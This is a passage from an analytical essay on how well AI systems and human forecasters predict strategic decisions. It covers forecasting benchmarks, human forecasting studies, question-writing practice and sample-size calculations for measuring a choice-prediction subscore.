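With so few models, though, a single weak one can produce a high correlation. Three of the four on the main ForecastBench leaderboard scored between 65.4 and 66.3, while Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, scored 61.5. Without Gemma, the correlation can drop to 0.46. Four models can be ranked in only 24 orders, so even perfect agreement would have a *p*-value of 0.083. Pooling all four panels, which include ten distinct models, gives a firmer result, a correlation of 0.73 with a *p*-value of 0.009.

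Li and colleagues argue that their index measures forecasting more than general capability, because it correlates more strongly with the forecasting benchmarks than with the Artificial Analysis index (0.76). The table provides a more direct test. In three of its four rows, general capability predicts forecasting results better than the game does, and the remaining row has only three models. This evidence suggests that models that are better overall tend to forecast better, and that a game about rivals adds little to that prediction.

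The index can also hide differences between its parts. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were the best models at forecasting quantities, but they did no better than guessing (50%) when asked which of two civilisations was more aggressive, more expansionist and so on. GPT-5.6 Sol was worse at forecasting quantities but was right 56% of the time on these comparisons. Across 11 models, general capability had a rank correlation of 0.84 with skill at forecasting quantities and 0.07 with skill at judging civilisations' character.

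That looks like a separate skill, and it is the part of the game closest to reading an actor's incentives. But the task may be too noisy to rank models. A statistical program with far more behavioural data than the models had was right only 59% of the time. With nearly every score between 50% and 56%, we should expect low correlations with other measures. The civilisations are also programs with fixed personalities, and Li and colleagues do not claim that success with them carries over to human societies.

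In a smaller experiment, four of the models advised an agent playing the game. Kimi K3 had the best forecasting score of the four, but plans made with its advice did worse on average than plans the agent reviewed on its own. Plans made with advice from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better. Four advisers are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is consistent with other game experiments that found a gap between predicting and acting.

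### Newer results by question type

BTF-2's successor, BTF-3, reports scores separately for two types of question. FutureSearch (2026) scored agents on 2,015 yes-or-no questions and 371 numeric ones between June and August 2026. The numeric score extends the Brier score to forecasts that spread probability over a range of values, and lower is again better.

| Agent | Yes-or-no questions | Numeric questions |
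|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.116 | 0.128 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.130 | 0.135 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.136 | 0.150 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 0.137 | 0.130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.139 | 0.134 |

Meta's Muse Spark and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra do equally well on yes-or-no questions, but Astra is 0.020 better on numeric ones. Their confidence intervals on the numeric questions barely overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The ranking of leading models can therefore change with the type of question. But these types are answer formats, and a numeric question may or may not depend on somebody's decision.

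FutureSearch also examined the questions on which Claude Opus 5 most outperformed the other models, to check that it hadn't already seen the answers. Most were deadline questions that it had correctly answered No. The strike question was of this kind, so newer models may be less likely to assume that announced plans will go ahead. But if most BTF-3 questions resolve No, as BTF-2's did, a model that leans towards No will outperform others on many such questions without understanding the people involved any better. Deadline questions that resolve Yes, like the one about the Brazilian bill, would test whether it does understand them better.

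### Designing a matched comparison

An auditor could run the missing comparison on BTF-2, whose data are public. After coding the questions, the auditor would compare open decisions (grades 3 and 4) with questions that have no single decider (grades 0 and 1). Routine decisions would make any difference between the two groups harder to detect, so the auditor should report them separately.

Next, the auditor pairs each choice question with a non-choice question to which the reference forecaster gave about the same probability. A 30% question should not be paired with a 70% one, even though they are equally uncertain, because a model that leans towards No would gain on the first and lose on the second. The paired questions should also have similar horizons. The auditor must not match questions on how badly the tested models did, because that would remove the difference the comparison is meant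 to measure.

For each model, the auditor then calculates

*D* = (*M*꜀ − *R*꜀) − (*M*ₒ − *R*ₒ)

where *M* is the model's Brier score, *R* is the reference forecaster's, and the subscripts stand for choice questions and other questions. In the invented example at the start, *D* is 0.020 for Model A and zero for Model B. If *D* is positive and about the same for every model, they share a weakness. If it differs between models, their ranking depends on the pool.

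A human crowd is a better reference than BTF-2's stronger system, which is itself made from AI forecasts and may make the same mistakes as the agents. If the system and the agents misread governments in the same way, *D* would be close to zero and the test would miss the weakness. The 568 Metaculus questions that Spiro collected each have a forecast from at least 20 people, but some resolved as early as 2019, so a model may remember the answers. When Chi and colleagues removed questions that had opened before GPT-5.4's training data ended, its accuracy without search tools fell from 69% to 53%. If models remember famous decisions better than they remember temperatures, leakage would make them look good at predicting choices.

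The auditor should test each model twice, once with its own searches and once with the same research notes as every other model. In BTF-2, the Opus agent led when agents did their own research, but Gemini beat it when both used identical notes, scoring 0.141 to Opus's 0.153 (lower is better). A weakness that appears only in the first test is in the model's research. The notes can make the second test too easy, though. If they already explain that Brazil is about to host a climate summit, the test no longer measures whether the model can work out why the government might act now.

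Running a model several times on each question would reduce the noise. When the researchers ran the Opus agent eight times on 200 hard questions, its forecasts fell on both sides of 50% for 75 of them. Experts could also read a random sample of good and bad forecasts from both groups without knowing the outcomes. That would show whether a difference in scores comes from misread intentions.

The number of questions limits how small a difference such a test could detect. The test would measure how much one agent's lead over another changes between the two groups of questions. With *n* pairs, the margin of error on that change is about 1.96 × *s* × √(2/*n*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between the agents' squared errors. The published interval for Opus against Gemini implies an *s* of about 0.18. If choice questions make up 39–79% of BTF-2, it can supply roughly 300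 to 700 pairs at most, and matching would discard some of them. With 300 pairs, the margin is 0.029.

That is enough to detect a weakness of 0.05 on choice questions, but not to show that two leading agents keep their order, because Opus and Gemini differ by only 0.012 overall. Reducing the margin to 0.010 would take about 2,500 pairs, more than BTF-2 and BTF-3 could supply together.

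## What studies of human forecasters show about predicting decisions

Decades before AI systems could attempt to predict decisions, researchers were testing how well people did it. Their results seem to conflict. In one series of experiments, students and experts who predicted the outcomes of real disputes did little better than guessing. In a forecasting tournament for American intelligence agencies, trained amateurs did well on questions about world affairs. Predicting decisions may be a separate and harder task, but the studies also differ in their format, the information forecasters had, and how cases were chosen.

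### Green and Armstrong's experiments

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three ways of predicting how six real conflicts ended, all of which participants were unlikely to recognise. Every forecaster received a short description of the conflict and a list of three to six possible decisions. Some, mostly students, used their own judgement to choose the most likely decision. Game theorists, who study how each side's best move depends on the other's, answered by email and could use any method. Other students acted out the conflict in groups, a method Green later called simulated interaction.

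To forecast the outcome of a nurses' strike over pay, students in each group played two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. They read their own role and a description of the dispute, then negotiated, usually for 45 minutes to an hour. If the two sides hadn't agreed after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator, a rule that imitated the employment law of the time. The group's decision counted as its forecast. Eighteen of the 22 groups chose the option that matched the real agreement.

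Only one of the six cases had no opponent. It asked what a drug company's board would do about one of its drugs, and game theorists were right 84% of the time. J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher whose earlier experiments had supplied much of the data, argued in *Assessing Game Theory* (2002) that this case made them look more accurate than they were. Without it, their average accuracy fell from 37% to 28%, about what guessing would achieve. Game theorists may be better at predicting a single self-interested actor than two sides reacting to each other, but one case isn't enough to establish that.

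Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, dropped the drug case and added three conflicts of the kinds game theorists had tried to predict in their research. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for all eight conflicts. Chance is the probability of picking the right option at random.

| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
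|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seeking government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover bid for a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company's investment in new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
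| Nurses' strike | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

Simulated interaction beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 2⁸, or 0.4%. The groups' most common answer was right in every conflict except the artists' protest, while the game theorists' most common answer was right in only three. More experience and more time on the task didn't make the game theorists more accurate.

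These results surprised people. Before giving talks, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners what accuracy they expected, and the median answers were 50% for game theorists and 40% for simulated interaction. Green found no evidence that the game theorists had built formal models, so the experiments tested their judgement rather than game theory itself.

Other kinds of expertise didn't help much either. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports that experts using no formal method were right about a third of the time. Experts who used structured analogies, listing similar past conflicts and checking how they ended, were right 45% of the time. Working together made no apparent difference, so the role-playing groups probably didn't succeed simply because several people discussed the case.

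In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong tested whether role-players did well because they saw the dispute from one party's point of view. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they classed as experts, and 103 second-year students of organisational behaviour to think through how each party would see the situation, without acting it out. Across nine conflicts, the experts were right 31% of the time and the second-years 33%, against 28% for guessing. Groups who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

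The exchange between the parties seems to be what helps. A person thinking alone has to imagine an offer, then the reply, then the answer to the reply, and an early mistake carries through to every later step. In a group, somebody else supplies the reply. These results are the best evidence in the human studies that predicting interacting decisions needs something that ordinary judgement lacks. Every method used largely the same information, so the students who relied on judgement didn't fail just because the outcomes were unpredictable.

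Eight conflicts are a small sample, and the researchers compiled six of the eight option lists after the conflicts ended. Green says he can't show that the cases are representative.

### How the intelligence tournament chose its questions

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament between teams of researchers. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which later gave rise to the firm Good Judgment. The project recruited thousands of volunteers, trained some of them in probability and grouped its most accurate forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into teams.

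These people weren't specialists in the countries they forecast. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) of Tetlock's book on the project, none of them had the secret information available to CIA analysts. The review says Tetlock concluded that the most important factor in their success was a real understanding of logic and probability. That fits the idea of one general skill, but a tournament that scores probabilities will reward people who handle them well, whatever the questions are about.

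IARPA gave every team the same questions. It wanted to help analysts make better probability judgements, and that required questions that resolved quickly. Most looked ahead between a month and a year. Early questions included whether the six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear programme would formally resume in 2011, whether the European Union would make Serbia an official candidate for membership by the end of that year, and whether gold would exceed $1,850 an ounce on 30 September. On the five-grade coding scale, the gold question is grade 1 and the question about the talks is grade 4, because each government's decision about the talks depended on what the others would accept.

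Nobody seems to have counted how many of the tournament's questions were about decisions, so the project's overall accuracy doesn't show how well its forecasters predicted them. An AI system's ForecastBench score doesn't show how well it predicts decisions either, for the same reason.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Tetlock and co-authors, describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance in forecasting questions, because the questions that matter most to policy may take decades to settle. It recommends combining questions that have clear answers but "shaky relevance" with others that are plainly relevant but hard to resolve. For example, whether North Korea's leaders would ever give up their weapons mattered more than whether talks would formally resume by 31 December, but only the question about the talks would be settled in time to score forecasters.

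A rigorous question can also be relevant. The resumption of talks, for example, was weak evidence about what North Korea wanted. Tetlock's earlier *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) is more ambitious, exploring how a new generation of tournaments could test the competing views of human nature behind policy debates. To test strategic skill, a tournament could ask several short-range questions that people would answer differently depending on whether they think a government is bluffing or committed.

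### Bueno de Mesquita's models

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, claims much better results for predicting decisions. He gets the facts from experts and the forecast from a mathematical model. The experts list everyone who can influence a decision, then estimate what outcome each player prefers, how much influence they have and how much they care about the issue (salience).

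A simple version of this approach takes an average of the preferred outcomes *x*, weighted by influence *w* and salience *s*:

forecast = Σ*xws* / Σ*ws*

In an invented example, three people are bargaining over a tariff, and each person's weight is their influence multiplied by the issue's salience to them. The finance minister wants 10% and has a weight of 50 × 0.8, or 40. The industry minister wants 30% and has a weight of 40 × 0.9, or 36. The prime minister wants 20% and has the most influence, but a low salience, so the weight is only 80 × 0.3, or 24. The forecast is the weighted average of their positions, (400 + 1,080 + 480)/100, or 19.6%. Bueno de Mesquita's own models also simulate rounds of bargaining in which players challenge one another, make offers and change position.

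If the models work, experts may know enough to predict decisions but be poor at combining what they know. Bueno de Mesquita makes this argument in a response to Tetlock's earlier finding that political experts forecast badly. He says expertise is an unusual accumulation of facts, and that nobody should have expected it to bring good judgement.

The best-known figure for the models' accuracy comes from Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst. An article on the Hoover Institution's website quotes him saying the agency tested a model on "scores of issues" before the outcomes were known and found it accurate 90% of the time. This timing is a strength, because nobody could adjust the inputs to fit the result. Other claims are harder to assess. *The New Nostradamus* credits Bueno de Mesquita with more than 2,000 predictions, and the host of Carnegie Council's *The Predictioneers Game* listed successes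 including the 1998 Good Friday Agreement in Northern Ireland.

A list of successful forecasts is of little use without the failures, and we can't judge a claim of 90% accuracy unless we know how hard the issues were to predict. Outsiders can't rescore forecasts made for the CIA or private clients without the original forecasts and the rule for counting one as correct. A forecast that a government will "make concessions" is much easier to get right than one that names the tariff.

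Feder gave a fuller account in an article for the CIA's internal journal, reprinted in 1995. He reported that traditional analysis had also been right about 90% of the time, but that the model was more precise, predicting the exact outcome about twice as often. The 90% figure alone is therefore no evidence that the model beat the analysts, and it suggests that many of the issues were fairly predictable.

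Bueno de Mesquita points to his published forecasts as a record that others can check. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) also compared a newer model with several alternatives on past European Union decisions. The newer model did better in most of the tests, which he called preliminary. One critical variable differed in only nine cases, so the data hardly tested that part of the model.

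### Why the accuracy figures are hard to compare

Green's experts were right about a third of the time, and the CIA's analysts about nine times in ten. Both groups were predicting decisions, so that can't explain the difference. Much of it probably comes from differences in the cases they predicted and how their predictions were scored.

A person who knows nothing about a conflict can score well or badly depending on the answer format. If they pick at random from a list of three possible decisions, one of which is correct, they will be right 33% of the time. If the list is instead split into three yes-or-no questions, one for each decision, they can answer No to all three and be right on 67% of them. With six decisions, the same approach would score 83%.

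Green's main measure also ignored how likely forecasters thought each option was. Suppose a student thought there was a 40% chance that the Dutch government would give in to the artists and a 45% chance of a compromise. The student had to choose the compromise and was marked wrong when the government gave in, although the Brier score would have treated the forecast as only moderately bad. Green partly addressed this by having five people rate, from 0 to 10, how useful each option would have been as a forecast. Simulated interaction averaged 6.6, the game theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1. Simulated interaction therefore kept its advantage when near misses got partial credit, but these ratings still aren't probabilities.

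The students averaged 31%, but their accuracy also varied widely between conflicts. On the artists' protest, three of 60 forecasts were right, when guessing would have produced about ten. On the nurses' strike, students were right nearly twice as often as chance. People with no insight would have scored near chance on every conflict, so these students apparently had firm expectations that fit only some of the outcomes. On eight different conflicts, the same students could have looked good at predicting decisions or done much worse than guessing.

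Professionals also find unusual outcomes hard to predict. A CIA analyst writes in *Limits of Prediction* (2019) that forecasting methods help, but when events break from the norm "even the most seasoned analyst regresses to throwing darts". A tournament forecaster can still do well if few questions depend on such events.

The forecasters also worked under different conditions. Green's students read a short description, often with the names disguised, and typically spent 15 to 30 minutes on it. Tournament forecasters could follow the news for months and, as *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* describes, make repeated forecasts on the same event. Superforecasters were also the best of thousands of volunteers, while Green's game theorists were the 21 who agreed to help out of 558 he contacted, and nobody had selected them for accuracy.

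To show that predicting decisions is a separate skill, researchers would have to measure the same people on both kinds of question. They could do this with data from the Good Judgment Project, which has published its questions and individual forecasts. Hundreds of people answered dozens of questions each. Researchers could code the questions by grade, score each person separately on open decisions and on data series, and correlate the two scores after correcting for reliability. With hundreds of forecasters, the correlation would be far more reliable than one based on four or five AI models. The result would apply to people who forecast from the news, but it wouldn't show whether the same people could predict Green's conflicts from a page of description.

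## Writing questions and tests for the missing skills

New forecasting questions can fill most of the empty cells that an audit finds in the blueprint, but the cells for choosing a move and carrying it out need a game, a negotiation or some other test in which the system acts.

### Writing a choice question

A question writer should start from the missing skill, because it determines what kind of actor to look for. To test whether forecasters can tell a bluff from a commitment, the question should be about someone who has made a threat or a promise and can still drop it. A regulator that approves nearly every application has too little discretion for this.

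Informed people should also disagree about what the actor will do. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse and colleagues instruct their question-writing agents to produce questions on which two very good forecasters could differ by at least 20 percentage points without either being obviously wrong. A reasonable forecast should ideally lie between 30% and 70%. An organiser can check this by asking a few people for quick, independent forecasts. The models under test are unsuitable for this check because they may all agree on a question that they have all misread.

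Resolution criteria should describe the act itself. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of whether the driverless-taxi company Waymo will "expand" to London. "Expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these could be months apart. The Brazilian recycling question in BTF-2 avoided this problem by requiring the chamber's own record to show that the full house had approved the bill, so putting the bill on the agenda didn't count. It also covered the case where deputies separated the bill from an older one and voted on it alone. Without that clause, the question could have resolved No even though the bill had passed.

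News reports can usually settle whether a prominent event happened, but less prominent decisions may get no coverage. *types of specification problems in forecasting* accepts credible media reports for a presidential election, because they rarely differ from the result. One of Bosse and colleagues' questions asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions lists. Their Gemini agents resolved it wrongly because they took a lack of reports as evidence that nothing had happened. Question writers should therefore prefer acts that leave an official record, and should name a second source in case the first disappears.

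Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend Tetlock's "clairvoyance test". A question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively how it resolved. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" fails because governments often fight without declaring war. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* says the headline shouldn't claim more or less than the resolution criteria do.

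A question's closing date can give away the answer. If it falls the day after a cabinet meeting, forecasters can infer when to expect a decision. Organisers can avoid this by giving a whole batch the same closing date, as Bosse and colleagues mostly did with 31 December. They should also avoid very short windows, which make No more likely. Every question needs a start date, and someone has to check that the answer wasn't already known by then. Liptay and colleagues removed questions from BTF-2 for that reason.

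Finally, the writer should check that a model can't answer the question by copying a market price. *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark with outcomes from Polymarket, lists market pricing in its prompt among the evidence a model should weigh, which invites copying. Searching the exchanges and forecasting platforms for the same question, or a close relative, takes a few minutes. Avoiding markets leaves the question without a ready-made reference forecast, so the organiser has to recruit people to provide one.

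### A threshold question rewritten

Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* advises readers to replace "Will Congress do a good job?" with a question about whether a named poll tracker will show Congress's approval rating above 40%. The new question is easy to settle, but no single actor decides an approval rating.

To turn it into a choice question, the writer needs a decision that somebody in Congress has to make. In this invented case, the Speaker of the House has promised a vote in early 2027 on banning members from trading shares, but many in the Speaker's party oppose the ban.

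| | Weak threshold question | Better choice question |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Will Congress's approval rating be above 40% in the tracker's first update after 31 May 2027? | Between 1 March and 31 May 2027, will the House hold a recorded vote on passing a bill that bans its members from trading individual shares? |
| What settles it | The tracker's figure | The House Clerk's record of votes |
| What counts as Yes | Any figure above 40% | A vote on any bill containing such a ban, whatever its number and whether or not it passes |
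| What doesn't count | A figure of 40% or lower | An announcement, a committee vote or a procedural vote |
| What a forecaster must judge | How opinion polls will move | Whether the Speaker will keep the promise, and whether members will force a vote if not |

On the five-grade scale, the weak question is grade 1. The better one is grade 4, because a majority of members can force a vote by signing a petition, and the Speaker has to guess whether they would. The question covers only whether the vote takes place, which keeps the focus on the Speaker's promise. If everyone the organiser consults puts the probability at 5%, or an exchange already lists the question, the organiser should drop it.

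### Questions about replies, sequences and promises

Conditional questions, which ask whether B will do Y if A does X, test whether a forecaster can predict how one party will respond to another. Bosse and colleagues' question set includes one on whether at least three American states would pay to keep national parks open if the federal government shut down between 15 October and 31 December 2025. They name conditional questions as a next step, as do Liptay and colleagues.

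The main weakness of conditional questions is that many conditions never occur. If each condition has a 20% chance, an organiser has to write about 2,200 questions to score 440. Writing them in pairs helps, because one of the two can always be scored. For example, one question might ask whether a union will strike if the government pays its members' arrears by 1 November, and the other whether it will strike if the government doesn't. But, as with Kennedy's blockade, the difference between the two answers isn't necessarily the effect of paying.

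The condition also needs its own resolution criteria. The federal government shut down on 1 October, two weeks before the parks question's window opened, and the question's headline leaves unclear whether a shutdown already under way would count.

Linked questions follow one dispute through several moves. In the Nigerian case, an organiser could have asked whether the union would suspend its warning strike, then whether the government would improve its offer, and then whether the union would call a new strike. *SocietyBench* (2026) does this on a large scale, using a timeline of 41 events between the United States and Iran. It generates 4,574 questions, asked from 25 points along the timeline, about whether something will happen in a given window. Another 503 questions are about the date of an event.

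Those 4,574 questions provide much less evidence than 4,574 separate disputes would, because a model that misjudges one government early on may get hundreds of them wrong. *SocietyBench* also replaces names and shifts dates so that models can't recall what happened, though a model may still recognise a well-known crisis from the order of events. Hiding names also prevents forecasters from using a leader's record, which is a legitimate source of insight.

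Questions about whether someone will carry out a stated plan most directly test whether a forecaster can tell a bluff from a commitment, but they are easy to write badly. Bosse and colleagues found that when a large institution had announced an intention, questions on whether it would act within three months "almost invariably resolve NO", because such institutions move slowly. Most of those answers probably reflect delay rather than insincerity. If 10% of such questions resolve Yes, a forecaster who always says 10% gets a Brier score of 0.09 without reading the announcements.

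A better question uses the actor's own timetable and allows for some delay, or asks about an early step that is hard to reverse, such as signing a contract. The writer should also take announcements from a complete list, such as every strike ultimatum in a country that year. Choosing the most dramatic ones would probably produce too many bluffs.

Live questions can also affect the events they cover. Metaculus tells writers to avoid questions where the published forecast could influence the event in a harmful way. For example, if a platform gives a 15% chance that a government will carry out a threat, the government may conclude that nobody believes it and act to restore its credibility. Metaculus also discourages questions that would give someone a reason to commit a harmful act if the stakes were high enough. Organisers can reduce the risk by keeping forecasts private until the question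 resolves. Pastcasting removes the risk because the actor has already decided.

### Reporting choices separately

Good questions about choices will have little effect on a benchmark if the organisers draw questions at random from a pool dominated by other subjects. If 250 of the 5,000 questions in a pool are about choices, a random sample of 500 would contain about 25 of them. With stratified sampling, which takes a fixed number of questions from each group, the organisers could include all 250 and add 250 of the others.

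They should then report a choice subscore, the Brier score on choice questions alone, with its own margin of error. The overall score needs weights. If a system scores 0.16 on choice questions and 0.12 on the rest, a plain average over the stratified sample is 0.14. Weighting the groups by their shares of the original pool gives 0.05 × 0.16 + 0.95 × 0.12, or 0.122. Either figure can be useful, but readers need to know which one they are seeing.

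*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) is a useful template for this kind of reporting. It gives separate results for nine sources, including Polymarket, Manifold and five kinds of data series. Its 4,974 main questions concern 4,119 events or series, and its margins of error account for questions that share an event. An auditor could report results the same way for questions grouped by who decides the answer.

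### How many choice questions are enough

A subscore is useful for comparing systems only if it rests on enough questions. For two systems that answer the same questions, the number needed is about

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × *s*/*d*)²

*d* is the difference in Brier score that the organisers want to detect, and *s* is again the standard deviation of the differences in squared error. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the systems are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it will detect a true difference of size *d* four times out of five. With *d* at 0.02 and *s* at 0.15, *n* is (2.80 × 7.5)², or about 440.

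The 0.15 is a reasonable assumption because Liptay and colleagues' published intervals imply an *s* of about 0.10 between their Opus agent and their stronger system, and about 0.20 between the Opus and Grok agents.

| Standard deviation of differences | To detect 0.05 | To detect 0.02 | To detect 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 31 | 196 | 784 |
| 0.15 | 71 | 441 | 1,764 |
| 0.20 | 125 | 784 | 3,136 |

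Applying the earlier rough estimates of the share of choice questions to each pool gives these totals:

| Pool or sample | All questions | Choice questions, rough range |
|---|---|---|
| BTF-2 | 1,417 | 550–1,120 |
| Prophet Arena sample | 1,367 | 27–205 |
| ForecastBench sample | 400 | 32–112 |
| Metaculus set | 113 | 42–97 |

Only BTF-2 reaches 440, and even it may fall short. If only half of its choice questions are about decisions that were still open, it has between 275 and 560 of them. Subscores for each row of the blueprint would need far more questions, and even the largest topic group in Bosse and colleagues' original set has only 337.

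ForecastBench could collect enough resolved choice questions by combining rounds. If each round supplies 15 to 55, a system would need to take part in roughly 8 to 29 rounds, or more if questions repeat.

The required number of questions, *n*, rises again when several questions concern the same dispute. If each dispute supplies *m* questions, and the differences between the systems have a correlation of *r* within a dispute, the organisers should multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With ten questions per dispute and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 3.7, so 440 questions become about 1,630, spread over 163 disputes. The extra questions need to cover new disputes, because even a thousand more about one crisis would hardly help.

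Producing and resolving 440 separate questions is manageable. With filters as strict as Bosse and colleagues', an organiser would need to start with about 4,100 rough questions to end up with 440. Careful manual resolution took an average of 13 minutes per question, or about 95 hours for 440.

### What simulations and games add

Real decisions are hard to judge, even for people who know everything that followed. Pozniak and Sania (2026) point out in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that governments pursue security, legitimacy, economic advantage and political survival at once, so people can disagree about whether a decision succeeded.

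A simulation lets researchers make a conditional question's condition true. Li and colleagues did this in Freeciv with edits such as destroying a city or changing one civilisation's attitude to another. Most of the 11 models predicted the direction of the effects better than chance, but none predicted their size well. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for predicting no effect, all 11 models scored below 0 and nine scored below −0.3.

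The models mostly overreacted. They changed their forecasts about as much after trivial edits, included as placebos, as after substantive ones. An ordinary conditional question couldn't have revealed this, because nobody can rerun a real dispute with and without the change. But the researchers wrote the edits, not the models, so the test only approximates predicting the effect of one's own move.

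Testing the last row of the blueprint requires the system to play a game. In Li and colleagues' experiment with advisers, Claude Opus 5 told the playing agent to spend its remaining gold on one fortified defender, which saved two cities. GPT-5.6 Sol recommended a tax rise to pay for defences against an attack that never came, and the agent's research suffered. Both pieces of advice depended on judging a rival's intentions and the consequences of being wrong, and the results of each were visible in the game.

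Such tests are rare in foreign policy. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 papers and other records and found 12 that directly evaluated AI in statecraft or a close substitute. Seven of the 12 used games such as Diplomacy and Civilization. The screen covered only titles and abstracts, and governments may have their own classified tests, so 12 is probably an undercount.

### What the CSIS benchmark records

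A benchmark from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI looks as if it might fill the gap. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes 400 scenarios written by experts, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. A model reads a scenario and recommends one of two or three responses. Swapping countries into the scenarios produces 66,473 questions.

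The benchmark records what models recommend, not whether they can predict what real leaders will do. In the escalation scenarios with two options, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended using force about 17% of the time and a small Llama 3.1 model about 45%, according to the project's web page, CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*. Neither figure is more accurate, because the scenarios have no correct answers. Jensen and colleagues say so and present the results as a study of preferences and biases.

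That is useful to anyone who might ask a model for advice. But whether a model recommends restraint or force doesn't show how well it can predict which governments will attack. To test prediction, the organisers would have to replace the invented scenarios with real disputes from after the models' training data ended, and ask what each government did next. Testing the quality of the advice would require an agreed way to judge the results.

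### Whether simulated actors behave like real ones

A system might learn to anticipate the actors in a simulation and still misjudge real governments. This objection is serious because researchers have to design the simulated actors or take them from a model. In the standard version of Freeciv, for example, several personality traits had little or no effect on how civilisations behaved, and wars rarely ended once they had started. Li and colleagues had to modify the game to give its rulers personalities worth inferring.

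Language models make more lifelike actors, but their behaviour can be odd too. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) put models in geopolitical scenarios where they could negotiate, match the other side or escalate. Across three English-language scenarios, they escalated only once in more than 700 valid decisions. A forecaster trained on such actors would conclude that governments almost never escalate. By contrast, the small Llama model's rate in the CSIS scenarios was 45%, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the model, the wording and the options.

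The format can also remove much of the strategy. The prompt in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) has one model make three decisions per round from a fixed list for each of five governments. No government can surprise the others with a move that isn't on the list, and because the same model decides for all five, none can keep a secret from the others. Pozniak and Sania add that simulations seldom measure whether agreements last, and that multiple-choice tests leave out the order of concessions and the slow building of trust.

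They answer the objection with a narrower claim. Simplified tests can be useful for limited tasks, such as spotting signs of escalation or listing a government's options, but they mislead when people treat them as measures of diplomatic judgement as a whole. A game can likewise show whether a system infers a rival's aims from the rival's behaviour and acts on that inference. If the system understood the rules but failed, that would be a warning that it may also fail in harder settings. Success would be weaker evidence about those settings, because real opponents have more ways to mislead.

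Simulated actors may not need to be realistic in every respect, either. The students who acted out real conflicts weren't diplomats or union leaders, yet their role plays predicted the outcomes about twice as often as unaided judgement did. Researchers could test language models the same way by giving separate models the roles in disputes too recent to be in their training data, running each negotiation many times, and comparing the results with what the real parties decided.
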